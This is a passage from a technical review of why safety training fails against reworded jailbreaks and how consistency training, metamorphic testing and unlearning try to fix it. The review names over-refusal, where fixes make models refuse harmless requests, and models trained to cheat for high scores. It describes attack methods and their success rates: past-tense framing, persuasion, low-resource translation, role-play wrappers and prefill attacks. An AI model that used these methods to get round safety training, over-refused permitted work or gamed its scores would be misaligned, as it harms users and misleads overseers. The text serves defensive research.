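Another explanation comes from Jain and colleagues' finding that the weight change made by safety fine-tuning has little effect on jailbreak inputs. Take one of the model's weight matrices, W, and call the change to it ΔW. When an input produces the internal activity a (a list of numbers) at that point, the trained model computes

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

The term ΔWa is everything that safety training adds at this step. ΔW responds mainly to a few patterns of activity, so ΔWa is large only if the vector a contains those patterns. For the most successful type of jailbreak, ΔWa was about as small as for harmless inputs, so the model computed little more than Wa, which is what it computed before safety training.

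Jain and colleagues also multiplied ΔW by a number greater than one to exaggerate the effect of the training. This made a model with ordinary supervised safety training more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs. The result suggests that ΔW still responded weakly to the jailbreaks, because multiplying a response of zero would have changed nothing.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found something similar in a much larger model, Google's open Gemma-4-31B. Karne prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests. The indirect version only implied the aim, the direct one stated it plainly, and the blunt one stated it without any softening. Gemma answered each version eight times and complied at least once with 52.6% of the indirect requests, 11.0% of the direct ones and 1.9% of the blunt ones.

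The indirect requests could still elicit harmful answers. Gemma refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original request, and both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344.

Karne also scored each request along a direction in the model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless prompts, measured in standard deviations of ordinary harmless prompts. Requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1 to 4.9, depending on the wording, while those it answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5. Softening the wording of the 344 requests lowered the score by 3.8. Consistent with Jain and colleagues' account, the successful rewordings produced internal activity much closer to that of safe inputs, though not identical to it.

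Past-tense requests may work differently. Park and colleagues found attention heads in Llama whose activity distinguishes the past tense from the present with up to 77% accuracy. Across their four models, switching off the heads they had linked to the jailbreak cut its success by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 for randomly chosen heads. They conclude that the model recognizes the harm in a past-tense request, but the past-tense signal prevents it from starting to refuse. Their experiment measured tense, not recognition of harm, so this conclusion is partly an inference. It fits what Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw in OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024. Summaries of its reasoning mentioned that a past-tense request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was historical.

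If rewording keeps the model from detecting that a request is harmful, developers need training that restores the detection. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes an attempt to do this in Llama-3.1-8B by training an adapter to make the model's internal activity on successful jailbreaks resemble its activity on failed ones. The model's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 46% to 7%, and its MMLU score barely changed.

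If the model recognizes the harm but something blocks the refusal, developers need a refusal mechanism that is harder to block. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusal in current models depends on a single dominant feature, which jailbreaks suppress. The researchers trained models to develop several independent refusal features and found that jailbreaks could not suppress all of them at once. Both approaches are more promising for covering other wordings than adding one phrase at a time, because neither requires developers to collect every possible wording.

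### Distance from the training examples

None of these experiments measures how quickly a fix weakens as prompts become less like the training examples. Wang (2026), in *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, proposed a way to measure this. The design is to select 47 jailbreak prompts with many close neighbors from a public collection of more than 80,000, fine-tune three models of 7 to 8 billion weights to refuse them, and test each model on 2,999 other prompts at varied distances from the training prompts. Distance is how far apart two prompts are in the model's internal representation after the number of dimensions is reduced. Wang presented the study at a seminar in May 2026 but does not appear to have published the results.

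The shape of the curve would help developers choose training examples. If refusal declines slowly with distance, a few well-spaced examples might cover a whole attack family, but if it drops sharply, developers would need examples close to almost every wording an attacker might use. The study would also need harmless prompts at the same distances. Jain and colleagues' work suggests that successful jailbreaks lie close to harmless prompts in the model's internal representations, so a fix that makes the model refuse distant jailbreaks could easily make it refuse harmless prompts as well.

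### Rewordings of requests to 2026 models

Rewording works much less often on the leading commercial models than on models from 2024. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. In one attack, another model reworded each request once, using a persuasion technique such as an appeal to authority, without seeing how the target replied. Franco counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that it was. The attack succeeded on 3.00% of requests to Opus 4.8, 0.42% to Fable 5 and 7.63% to Fable 5.1.

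These rates aren't comparable with Karne's 52.6%, because Karne used different requests and judges and gave Gemma eight chances to comply with each request. Even so, the rates show that a model can resist most simple rewordings.

Franco also tried fixed templates, such as encodings and stock role-play framings, on the two older models. The templates succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Persuasive rewording worked about 18 times as often on Opus 4.8 and about 12 times as often on Fable 5. We would expect this gap if developers had trained thoroughly against well-known templates and the fixes had covered new wordings less completely. But Franco had no access to the training, and templates may simply be easier to recognize.

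One-shot persuasion succeeded on 0.7% of the prompts that got any reply from Fable 5 and 9.5% of those that got one from Fable 5.1. This looks like a regression, but Franco used a different model to write the rewordings for Fable 5.1. A better attacker probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because another attack, which searches through many rewordings using the target's replies as a guide, also had a new attacker model, and its success rate by the same measure rose only from 9.7% to 12.1%. Since the persuasive rewordings didn't depend on the target's replies, Franco could settle whether Fable 5.1 is more vulnerable to them by sending it the saved prompts from the Fable 5 test.

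Rewording harmful requests in the past tense still works on some products. *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports success rates of up to 41% on the image generator GPT-Image-2 and 57% on Gemini Nano Banana Pro.

### Translations

Andriushchenko and Flammarion noted that safety training tended to carry over to other languages better than to other tenses, even though translation changes nearly every word of a request. They proposed that a request and its translation produce similar activity inside a model, while different tenses necessarily produce distinct activity. Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, provide evidence for the claim about languages. They found that the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusal, when derived from one language, also worked in others.

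Poor translations can make a model look safer than it is, because the model may not understand the request. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), a study that included older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, found that translating a harmful request no longer worked well on its own. When the researchers spread requests over several turns and replaced machine translation with human translators, success rates rose by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu. They concluded that bad translation, not better safety training, had kept the earlier rates down in those languages.

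*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested safety in 18 languages, using translated prompts as well as prompts that mix languages or write a language in a different script. The languages were ranked in four groups by how much training data exists for them, and safety dropped sharply between the second and third groups in every model tested. Ifebi and colleagues traced the failures to very weak internal activity along the refusal directions, so the refusal mechanism was intact but the request did not trigger it. A developer who fixes a jailbreak in English should therefore rerun it in less common languages and mixed scripts, using translations that a native speaker has checked.

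## Metamorphic testing and consistency training

If a model refuses a harmful request, it should also refuse a translation of that request. Software testers use the term metamorphic relation for this kind of rule, which specifies how a known change to the input should affect the output, if at all. With such rules, a developer can test a fix on thousands of rewordings without working out the right response to each one. A developer can also train a model to follow the rules, which researchers call consistency training.

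### The oracle problem

Every test needs an oracle to decide whether an output passes. For many programs, nobody knows the right output or finding it takes too much effort, which testers call the oracle problem. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the network is large, it is hard to check that no shorter route exists.

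In metamorphic testing, a tester runs a program again on a related input and compares the two outputs. Suppose the program finds the shortest route between two points. If every road runs both ways, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, so a tester who doesn't know the correct distance can still detect a fault by swapping the two ends and getting a different result. The tester can also pick a point C on the reported route and check that the distances from A to C and from C to B add up to the total. In one example, a programmer had left out the step that keeps the shorter of two distances. The program reported a plausible distance of 34, but these extra tests exposed the fault.

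Passing these tests doesn't prove that the program is right. A program that reported a distance of zero for every pair of points would pass both. The relation also has to suit the problem. For example, swapping the ends is a bad test on a map with one-way streets, where the distance can depend on the direction of travel.

Chen also co-wrote *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies. It explains why the oracle problem is severe for language models: a prompt can have many acceptable answers, the same prompt can get different replies, and requirements such as harmlessness are hard to turn into exact checks.

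To test for jailbreaks, a tester has to know whether the model should refuse a request and whether it did. A metamorphic relation helps only with the first. If a plain request is clearly harmful, the relation implies that the model should refuse its rewordings too. If people disagree about a borderline request, the tester can still check whether the model treats its rewordings alike. In both cases, a judge still has to decide whether each reply is a refusal, and automated judges make many mistakes.

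### Relations for refusals

Let D(x) be the model's decision on a request x, either to refuse or to answer, and let t be a change that keeps the meaning, such as a translation. The basic safety relation is

D(t(x)) = D(x)

Metamorphic testing can check whether a model treats paraphrases of a prompt the same way. *MrGuard* (2025), which describes a safety filter for prompts in many languages, applies this idea to translation and scores the share of translated pairs that get the same safety label in both languages.

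A model that refuses everything satisfies this relation and gets a perfect consistency score, because D(x) and D(t(x)) are both refusals. A model that answers everything does too. A fix can therefore raise the score just by making the model refuse more. The Qwen model that refused 98.5% of harmless prompts after past-tense training came close to refusing everything.

The tester therefore also needs changes that should alter the decision. Let u be a change that removes the harm but keeps most of the wording, such as turning a request to break into another person's account into a request to recover your own. The opposite relation is

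if D(x) = refuse, then D(u(x)) = answer

A model that refuses everything fails this test, but one that answers everything passes, because the condition applies only when the model refuses x. Both models fail the stricter rule D(u(x)) ≠ D(x), but a model that answered only harmful requests would still pass. To detect that model, the tester has to specify the right decision for at least one request.

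| Model | Same decision on t(x) | If x refused, u(x) answered | Different decision on u(x) | Harmful x refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Answers everything | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Answers only harmful requests | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Refuses only harmful requests | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A practical test therefore starts with a request known to be harmful, then adds rewordings the model should refuse and similar but harmless requests it should answer. PatchBench comes close to this design with its mix of harmful rewordings and harmless prompts. Because replies vary at random, the tester should also sample several replies to each prompt and compare refusal rates.

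### When a rewording is a different request

The basic relation assumes that t keeps the meaning, but people can disagree about whether it does. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 relations from earlier research. Under these relations, changing a text's tense should not affect the output for sentiment analysis, which rates how positive a text is, but should change it for question answering, presumably because "Who is president?" and "Who was president?" are different questions.

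A question about how people once did something dangerous is harder to classify. Its purpose may be different, since a historian could ask it. But if the old method still works, a full answer gives the same practical help whether the question is in the past or present tense.

One solution is to compare whether the replies are harmful instead of whether the model refuses. Let H(x) be 1 if the reply to x gives usable help with the harmful act, and 0 otherwise. The relation becomes H(t(x)) = H(x). Suppose a model refuses the plain request but answers the past-tense question with dates, people and consequences, leaving out the method. It violates the refusal relation but satisfies the harm relation, which seems right. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's judges used something close to H, because they compared each past-tense reply with the original request. Their result therefore doesn't assume that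 a model should refuse every question about the history of a dangerous act.

Even H isn't enough for some rewordings. If a request about self-harm is changed from "I" to "someone", the model loses a sign that the user may be in danger. It should withhold the method in both cases, but the "I" version also calls for support.

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.8 refused a request for slurs to use against one ethnic group. The request was then automatically edited into a question about which slurs would be used against another group. The model listed some, presenting the list as possibly useful for education or content moderation, and it complied again in four repeats. The researchers counted this as a failure, but even careful readers could disagree about that, because the edited version no longer indicates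 that the user wants to insult anybody, and a content moderator might reasonably ask it.

A safety-trained model asked to reword a harmful request may refuse or quietly soften it. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) avoids this by preparing fixed rewordings in advance, mostly with machine translation and other tools that have no safety filter. For indirect and hypothetical framings, the researchers used a language model with instructions that suppress refusals, then checked that the rewordings kept the original intent.

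### How often the alarms are false

The largest study of metamorphic testing on language models shows how much these problems matter for ordinary language tasks. Cho and colleagues built 36 of their 191 relations into a tool called LLMORPH. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all released before 2025, across four tasks, including question answering and sentiment analysis. None of the tasks involved refusing harmful requests.

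In an example from *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), GPT-4o had to answer a question from a short passage about glaciers, or reply "unknown" if the passage didn't contain the answer. It correctly replied "unknown", but gave a wrong answer when the LLMORPH tool added stray spaces to the text. The tool detected the fault without knowing which answer was right.

On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0% to 80%. The researchers checked more than 900 of these violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. False alarms most often occurred because the tool had changed the input too much or too little. In other cases, both outputs were acceptable but the automatic comparison failed to recognize this.

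The relations also missed nearly three quarters of the wrong answers. In about 27% of the tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held, often because the model made a similar mistake twice. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the relation failed. But the relations caught failures that an ordinary test of the original question would have missed, because in about 11% of the tests the original answer was right and the relation still failed.

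False alarms are less common when the rules of the task guarantee that a change keeps the meaning. *LGMT* (2026) builds its metamorphic relations from formal logic, which has fixed rules for rewriting a statement into an equivalent one. An audit of sampled reports suggested that few were false alarms. Nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether two requests are equally harmful.

Moshood and colleagues show how bad the false alarms can be for refusals on current models. They started from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are the developers' reports on the models and their tests. They treated the safety claims in these cards as a specification, the list of things a program is supposed to do. They then took 97 harmful prompts from an existing benchmark and made 1,836 variants using seven kinds of edit, such as swapping in synonyms, paraphrasing or naming a different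 social group. Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts.

Three automated judges voted on each reply and flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original request but complied with a variant. People then checked all 312 and confirmed 19 (6.1%). In 159 cases, the edit had removed the harmful intent, so the model may have been right to answer. In many others, the model had not actually complied. Repeating the test would not have filtered these cases out, because about 80% of the repeated replies to the flagged variants again counted as compliance.

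The edits usually kept the harmful intent. They did so in 89% of a separate sample of 150 variants, compared with 28% of the variants in the flagged cases. The difference can arise because a well-trained model answers harmless variants much more often than harmful ones. For example, if 900 of 1,000 variants are still harmful and 100 are now harmless, a model that answers 1% of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones will produce nine real failures and 50 false alarms. If a fix then cuts the real failures to one, 50 of the 51 apparent failures will be false alarms. Unchecked alarms therefore become less reliable as the model gets safer.

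The 19 confirmed failures still matter because they contradicted six of the nine documented claims that the researchers could test by checking for refusals. There may be more failures, since people read only the flagged cases and the judges could have mistaken some harmful replies for refusals. The human checkers agreed with one another only moderately, which again shows how hard it is to decide whether two requests are the same.

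Tests in several languages need similar checks. Moshood and colleagues cite Xing et al., who wrote seven metamorphic relations for the multilingual benchmark LLMSafetyChoice to test whether safety behavior stays consistent under controlled changes. A poor translation can hide real failures, and it can also cause a false alarm by removing the harmful content.

Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, recommends running a set of relations every time a model changes and checking whether the failure rate shifts. This is sensible because a badly reworded prompt stays in the test set and will often cause the same false alarm before and after the change. For refusals, though, the comparison can mislead. When an edit has removed the harm from a prompt, a careful model that refuses the original and answers the variant violates the relation, while a model that refuses both passes. A fix that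 caused over-refusal would lower the failure rate and look like an improvement, unless the developer also tested the opposite relation.

### Training a model to follow the relation

Developers can also use the basic relation as a training target. If a model refuses a plain request but answers it inside a jailbreak, they can train it to respond to the jailbreak as it did to the plain request. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this, training on the model's output and training on its internal activations.

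The output-level method is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had developed to make models ignore misleading hints. To apply it to jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues took harmful requests from a benchmark and wrapped each one in several jailbreaks, such as role-play. They ran the model on the plain and wrapped versions and kept the pairs where it refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. They then fine-tuned the model, in one pass through the data, to give its plain-request refusal in response to the wrapped request. If the refusal consists of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training minimizes

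−Σ log P(yᵢ | wrapped request, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

This sum is small when the model gives every token of the refusal a high probability. The calculation is the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but the current model writes the replies, so the developer doesn't have to collect new ones whenever the model or the safety policy changes. BCT also avoids unfamiliar answers, which Fraser and colleagues found can damage a model's safety.

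Activation consistency training (ACT) doesn't train on replies at all. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and after each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for that token. In ACT, the researchers record these numbers while the original model reads the plain request. They then train the model to produce nearly the same numbers when it reads the wrapped version. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

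loss = average over t and l of ‖h(wrapped, t, l) − h₀(plain, t, l)‖²

Here t is a token position, l is a layer, h is the activation vector of the model being trained, and h₀ is the fixed activation vector of the original model. The double bars mean the length of the difference between the two vectors, so the loss is zero only if they match at every position and layer in the average.

A wrapped prompt has more tokens than a plain one, so many of its tokens have no counterpart. Irpan and colleagues therefore compare only the longest ending that the two prompts share. If a jailbreak puts its text before the request, this ending includes the whole request. If it adds text afterward, the shared ending may contain little more than an end marker, which makes ACT less effective, although it still gave some protection.

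The largest model they trained was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. They tested it on two sets of jailbreaks, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. For comparison, they also trained it with DPO and ordinary fine-tuning on replies from an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Average attack success | Harmless requests answered, average |
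|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| Replies from an older model | 11.2% | 13.9% | 12.6% | 85.1% |

BCT stopped about nine tenths of the successful attacks but also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. ACT caused fewer of these needless refusals but stopped far fewer attacks. The figures for harmless requests are rough because the two sets contain only 191 prompts in total, and the judge that detected needless refusals agreed with the researchers on 79% of a deliberately difficult sample.

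The training data explains the over-refusal. Every target was a refusal, so a model could fit the data perfectly by refusing everything, just as it could pass the basic relation. The researchers expected that adding harmless prompts with helpful answers would solve this, but they didn't test it here. They also note that other BCT settings were somewhat less safe but refused fewer harmless requests.

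The table doesn't show a clear benefit from fresh replies either. Fine-tuning on the older model's replies let through more attacks than BCT but preserved more helpful answers. Irpan and colleagues call their evidence mixed and suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash may not have been old enough for training on its replies to do harm.

BCT made the model's outputs consistent, but not its internal activations. In a sycophancy experiment on Gemma 3 4B, which tested whether the model agreed with users' mistaken opinions, BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, while ACT brought them closer together. The two methods seem to teach different solutions, but combining them on Gemini gave about the same results as BCT alone. With both methods, 6.6% of attacks succeeded and the model answered 75.7% of harmless requests.

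*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a later method in which the model replies to prompts during training, instead of writing all the target replies beforehand as in BCT. Training compares these replies with what the same model would do on the matching prompt. The method did better than the fine-tuning version against jailbreaks in three model families and largely avoided that version's losses in general ability.

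### When the plain behavior is wrong

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a request wrapped in a jailbreak prompt as it responds to the same request asked plainly. If the model already answers a harmful request when asked plainly, the training teaches it to answer the wrapped version too. Irpan and colleagues state this limit and removed such cases from their data. This filtering relies on a judge, and any harmful reply that the judge misclassifies as a refusal becomes a training target.

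In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion weights to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. Among models that had learned to cheat by getting a high score without doing the task, BCT reduced the cheating in 19 of 20 runs and ACT in all 20, with average falls of 48.5 and 55.2 percentage points.

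Another group of models had learned to agree with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. ACT made this worse in most runs, by 18.8 points on average. BCT raised it by 10 points on average, but the runs varied too much to rule out chance. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training disrupted cheating because the cheating took many forms, but strengthened agreement with users because that was a single, stable behavior.

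Irpan and colleagues found that both methods generally reduced agreement with mistaken users. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from their own results to the starting models, since Irpan and colleagues' models usually gave good answers to plain prompts, while theirs showed the unwanted behavior from the start. The increase also nearly disappeared in Llama models that had already received ordinary chat training, so a developer repairing a finished chatbot faces less risk than these results might suggest.

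They also scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, which is still low, but it rose in 489 of 494 runs. Further training of almost any kind can weaken refusals, so consistency itself may not be the cause. A developer would still need to retest for harmful answers after this kind of training.

### Testing a model trained on the relation

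Suppose a developer measures how often role-play framings change a model's decisions and then trains the model to ignore those framings. A low failure rate before the training would have been some evidence that the model recognizes harm however a request is worded, but a low rate afterward may only mean that the model has learned to handle role-play. It is still a fault if role-play changes the model's decision, but passing this test now provides little evidence about how the model handles other kinds of change.

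In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used four consistency methods, including BCT and ACT, to train two small models from 2024 to ignore hints about the answer to a multiple-choice question. All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often, which is the usual test. But that test misses the fact that correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The models had learned to ignore hints and were no better at telling when a hint was right.

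The position of the hint also mattered. In training, it always came before the question. On Llama-3.1-8B, ACT removed 82% of the model's tendency to follow wrong hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% when similarly strong hints came after them. With the hint at the very end of the prompt, BCT left the same model slightly worse than before training. A test with only wrong hints in the trained position would have missed these failures. The experiment used hints rather than harmful requests, but a model could learn to ignore a jailbreak's wrapping just as narrowly.

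To find out whether a fix covers other wordings, the developer has to keep whole kinds of change out of the training data, as Kim and colleagues did. Irpan and colleagues tested on jailbreaks both from training and from outside it, and reported a single success rate for the two groups combined. If 70% of the test cases had used jailbreaks from training and none of those had succeeded, the overall rate of 5.7% would mean that 19% of the other cases had succeeded.

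The same applies to the opposite relation. A developer who trains on harmless neighbors to reduce over-refusal needs to test on neighbors made with other kinds of edits. Relations left out of training also become less independent if the developer repeatedly uses them to pick the best model version, so the developer should reserve some for the final check.

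## Whether a fix for one attack helps or harms resistance to another

Training a model to resist one attack family can change how it responds to a different one. When training that improves one behavior also changes another, researchers call the effect positive transfer if the second behavior improves and negative transfer if it worsens. For example, a fix for role-play attacks might also stop encoded requests, which would save the developer some work. If the fix instead makes encoded requests succeed more often, the middle whack-a-mole claim, that a fix itself causes some new failures, is true.

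### Why training on one attack affects another

Let L_A be the loss, the number that training tries to make small, on examples of attack A, and L_B the loss on examples of attack B, with a refusal as the target in both cases. The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. To reduce L_A, the simplest training method moves the weights a small step against its gradient, g_A:

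new weights = old weights − η g_A

Here η is the step size. This step also changes L_B, by about

−η (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B is the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries. L_B falls along with L_A if the dot product is positive, but rises if it is negative, because the gradients are then opposed.

Take a model with only two weights, with g_A = (3, 1) and η = 0.01. The step lowers L_A by about 0.01 × (9 + 1), or 0.10. Its effect on L_B depends on g_B:

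| g_B | g_A · g_B | Approximate change in L_B |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 5 | −0.05 |
| (1, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, 1) | −5 | +0.05 |

If the developer has examples of both attacks, training on them together can avoid the harm in the last row. The two gradients add up to (1, 2), and a step against that sum lowers L_A by about 0.05, half as much as training on A alone, and leaves L_B roughly unchanged.

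Joint training also has limits. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh trained image classifiers to resist several kinds of small change to a picture, and none matched the robustness of classifiers trained against each kind alone. They also proved that some such trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical setting. The proof doesn't carry over directly to jailbreaks, because a language model can resist every attack family by refusing everything, so any unavoidable trade-off for language models would also have to involve harmless requests.

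The gradient formula is only reliable for very small steps, because it assumes each loss changes linearly. Suppose the exact change in L_B in the first row is −5η + 50η². At a step size of 0.01, L_B falls by 0.045, close to the predicted 0.05. At 0.1 it doesn't change, and at 0.2 it rises by 1. An update in a helpful direction can therefore harm resistance to B if the step is too large. Fine-tuning also takes many steps, and both gradients change after each one.

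Most developers also train with optimizers such as AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. These optimizers rescale the step for each weight separately, which can reverse the effect on B. If g_B is (−1, 2), a plain step against (3, 1) raises L_B slightly, but a step rescaled to go against (1, 1) lowers it.

Finally, the loss can fall a lot while the attack success rate barely changes, for example when training raises the probability of a refusal from 1% to 5%.

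A developer can calculate these dot products for known attacks, and might use them to spot a likely conflict before training. An undiscovered attack has no examples from which to calculate a gradient. Most of what we know about transfer therefore comes from training models on one problem and testing them on others.

### Training for calm and training against jailbreaks

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-27B, an open model from 2025, separately against sycophancy, jailbreaks and frustrated replies. They then tested each version on all three problems and on prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply.

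| Training | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Against sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Against jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| For calm replies | 0.94 | 0.87 (disputed) | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Lower is better in every column. The sycophancy score measures how far a user's wrong suggestion sways the model's answers, relative to the untrained model. To measure frustration, the user rejected the model's answer to a math puzzle 20 times in a row, and a judge scored each reply from 0 to 10. The prefill score measures how much a prefill attack increases compliance.

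Training against jailbreaks cut sycophancy by more than half and nearly eliminated frustrated replies, but it had essentially no effect on jailbreaks, where the scores of 0.49 and 0.51 differ by about two prompts in a hundred. This run used BCT, the output-level form of consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues had found very effective against jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set may have been too small, since only 164 harmful requests passed the filter for this model.

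Gautam and colleagues suggest that the training transferred to sycophancy because jailbreaks and sycophancy both involve a confident but misleading context, which the model learned to resist. Part of the effect on frustration may come from fine-tuning in general. A control model trained on 1,868 ordinary instructions also had a lower frustration score on the math puzzles, falling from 4.50 to 3.20, about a third of the drop that followed jailbreak training.

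The most alarming result in the table is a rise in jailbreak success from 0.49 to 0.87 after training for calm. The main text attributes this to the model learning to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. But an appendix gives the same two numbers as the share of harmful requests that the model refused, which would mean the training made the model much safer.

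The appendix is probably right. It compares the result with the control model, which refused 65% of the requests, and with three other training methods, and its discussion treats all the figures as refusals. If so, the main text reports a large positive transfer as a negative one. Rescoring the replies would show which version is correct. Until then, the 0.87 isn't good evidence that fixing one problem caused another.

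The training method seems to explain the rise in frustration after sycophancy training, from 4.50 to 5.91, better than any conflict between resisting sycophancy and staying calm. The method matches the model's internal activity on plain and altered prompts. When the researchers used it to train directly against frustration, the score still rose, to 5.87.

Another test of the calm model shows negative transfer more clearly. The attack prompt lists biographical facts about a notorious person, which may lead the model to take on that person's identity and views. A judge scored the replies from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer answers.

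| Position of the facts | Untrained model | Control | Trained for calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 52.6 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| After the question | 77.8 | 67.8 | 48.0 |

The same training helped when the facts came first, but when they came last, the score fell for all five people tested. The control accounts for 10 of the 30 points lost, so about 20 probably came from the calm examples themselves. Gautam and colleagues think the model had learned to cooperate with users who push back, and treated the facts at the end as an instruction to play a role. This explanation is plausible, and they gave the same one for the disputed jailbreak result. They conclude that training on one problem helps with another when both need the same correction, and does harm when they need opposite ones.

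All of the transfer results come from one model, and a separate experiment shows that generalizing from one model is risky. The researchers trained five models to resist jailbreaks by making their attention patterns the same on plain and altered prompts. This cut jailbreak success on one test from 49% to 24% for Gemma-3-27B. Qwen3-4B had little room to improve because it already refused nearly everything, and only 65 requests passed its training filter, but training still made it much less safe, raising jailbreak success on the same test from 6% to 27%.

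### Training against harmful answers

The fixes for other wordings mostly taught a model which requests to refuse. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, instead trained models to make harmful answers less probable, a form of unlearning. The harmful answers to a request tend to look alike, however an attacker disguises the request.

They used 100 harmful requests, none of them in jailbreak form. Each came with a refusal and with a harmful answer written by an uncensored version of Llama 3, which answers requests that ordinary chat models refuse. They mixed in 1,000 ordinary conversations. Their method, Safe Unlearning, adds three losses together. Two are familiar: one raises the probability of the refusals, and the other preserves normal replies. The third applies to each request x and its harmful answer y:

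−log σ(−β log [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)])

P is the current model's probability of giving the harmful answer, and P₀ is the original model's. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. With β at 1, this loss starts at 0.69, when the two probabilities are equal. When the answer has become a thousand times less probable, the loss is about 0.001, and lowering the probability further reduces it very little.

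The researchers tested two 2024 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on 100 other harmful requests. For comparison, they trained a version of each model on only the refusals and ordinary conversations. They had trained the "no fix" models on the ordinary conversations too, so those models work as a control.

| Attack | Llama: no fix | Refusals only | Unlearning | Mistral: no fix | Refusals only | Unlearning |
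|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0.8% | 74.2% | 27.3% | 1.7% |
| Strings found by automated search | 73% | 68% | 4% | 87% | 84% | 5% |
| Repeated rewording by another model | 80% | 69% | 15% | 73% | 65% | 26% |
| Prefill attacks | 87% | 88% | 0% | 92% | 85% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues summarize their result as a fall in attack success from more than 70% to less than 10%, which is true for most of the attacks but not for repeated rewording. The result is still strong evidence of positive transfer, because the models had seen neither the attacks nor the test requests in training. Fine-tuning only on refusals, with the same training requests, transferred poorly.

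The prefill result suggests why. If a model has only learned to begin its reply with a refusal, an attacker can bypass the refusal by writing the beginning of the reply. Unlearning also makes the later parts of a harmful answer improbable, so the model is less likely to continue from the attacker's opening.

The models' internal activity fits this account. In the original Llama, plain harmful requests formed one cluster, but adding different jailbreaks moved them into new clusters. Harmful answers to different questions stayed close together, and many shared phrases, such as ones announcing a plan. After training, Llama was extremely unlikely to announce a plan in reply to a harmful request it had not been trained on, while the probability that it would open a harmless answer in a similar way fell only from 0.934 to 0.928.

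The amount of unlearning mattered too. The researchers also trained Llama with DPO on the same data, using two values of β. With one, the harmful answers remained fairly probable, and handwritten jailbreaks succeeded 24.1% of the time. With the other, the harmful answers became extremely improbable, and the jailbreaks succeeded 0.2% of the time. A developer's conclusion about how well the same examples transfer could therefore depend on β.

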